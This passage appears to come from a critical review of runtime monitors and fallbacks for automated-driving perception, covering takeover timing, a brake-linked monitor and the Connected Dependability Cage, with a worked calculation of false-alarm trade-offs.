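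Handing control to the driver carries risk. Wang and Zhou cite earlier research in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in situations that were not critical. They also examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. This shows that a conflict can get worse while the driver is responding. It doesn't show that the takeovers caused the danger, because many drivers probably intervened when a conflict was already developing. Frequent false takeover requests might also teach drivers to respond slowly.

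The false alarm rate must be lowest when an alarm stops the car. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to the brakes in a simulator, where it reduced a planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. As they acknowledge, the test could not show the drawbacks of unnecessary stops because every simulated scenario was dangerous. On the real drives, the same kind of monitor missed about half of the collision episodes even when it raised a false alarm every two minutes, which is too often for a car to stop on a motorway.

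### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam and colleagues combine several responses in one design. It has two monitors:

- The function monitor compares the object lists of several perception networks within a zone around the car, whose size depends on speed and steering. If one network disagrees with the others, the system leaves it out.
- The anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data, using autoencoders and related generative networks on camera images.

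An alarm from the anomaly monitor starts a recording and is meant to switch the car to a fallback that uses no learned model. The fallback clusters lidar points and fits a simple shape to each cluster, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can then continue under restrictions or stop, and a remote operator can step in.

The evaluation consists of two staged scenarios in a car park, although the abstract describes extensive vehicle testing. In the first, a Volkswagen ID.3 approached a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network detected a truck, the lidar network detected no vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The anomaly monitor raised an alarm, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception network on that recording,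 the same scene no longer raised an alarm. This is little evidence of how the system would respond to other people lying on other roads, because the network was retrained on the scene used to test it. The missing alarm is also an improvement only if the rest of the system now brakes for the person.

Aslam and colleagues give no false alarm counts, and they state that they have not yet validated the switch to the fallback. Validation matters for cases like the person lying on the ground, who does not look like an upright cylinder. The fallback might therefore not classify the pedestrian who caused the alarm, although it could still report an obstacle.

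Even a working fallback can make a car less safe if most alarms are false. Suppose the main network misses 5% of objects in ordinary conditions and 40% after a shift, while the simpler fallback misses 15% in both. If 1.8% of alarms are genuine, the main network misses an average of 5.6% of objects during alarms, and switching to the fallback nearly triples the misses. If 64% are genuine, the main network misses 27%, and switching almost halves the misses. Both networks miss the same share of objects when 29% of alarms are genuine. If a shift occurs once every 50 hours and the detector catches 90% of shifts, switching breaks even at about one false alarm every 23 hours. A test would need at least 68 hours of ordinary driving with no false alarms to support a claim that the detector stays within that limit.
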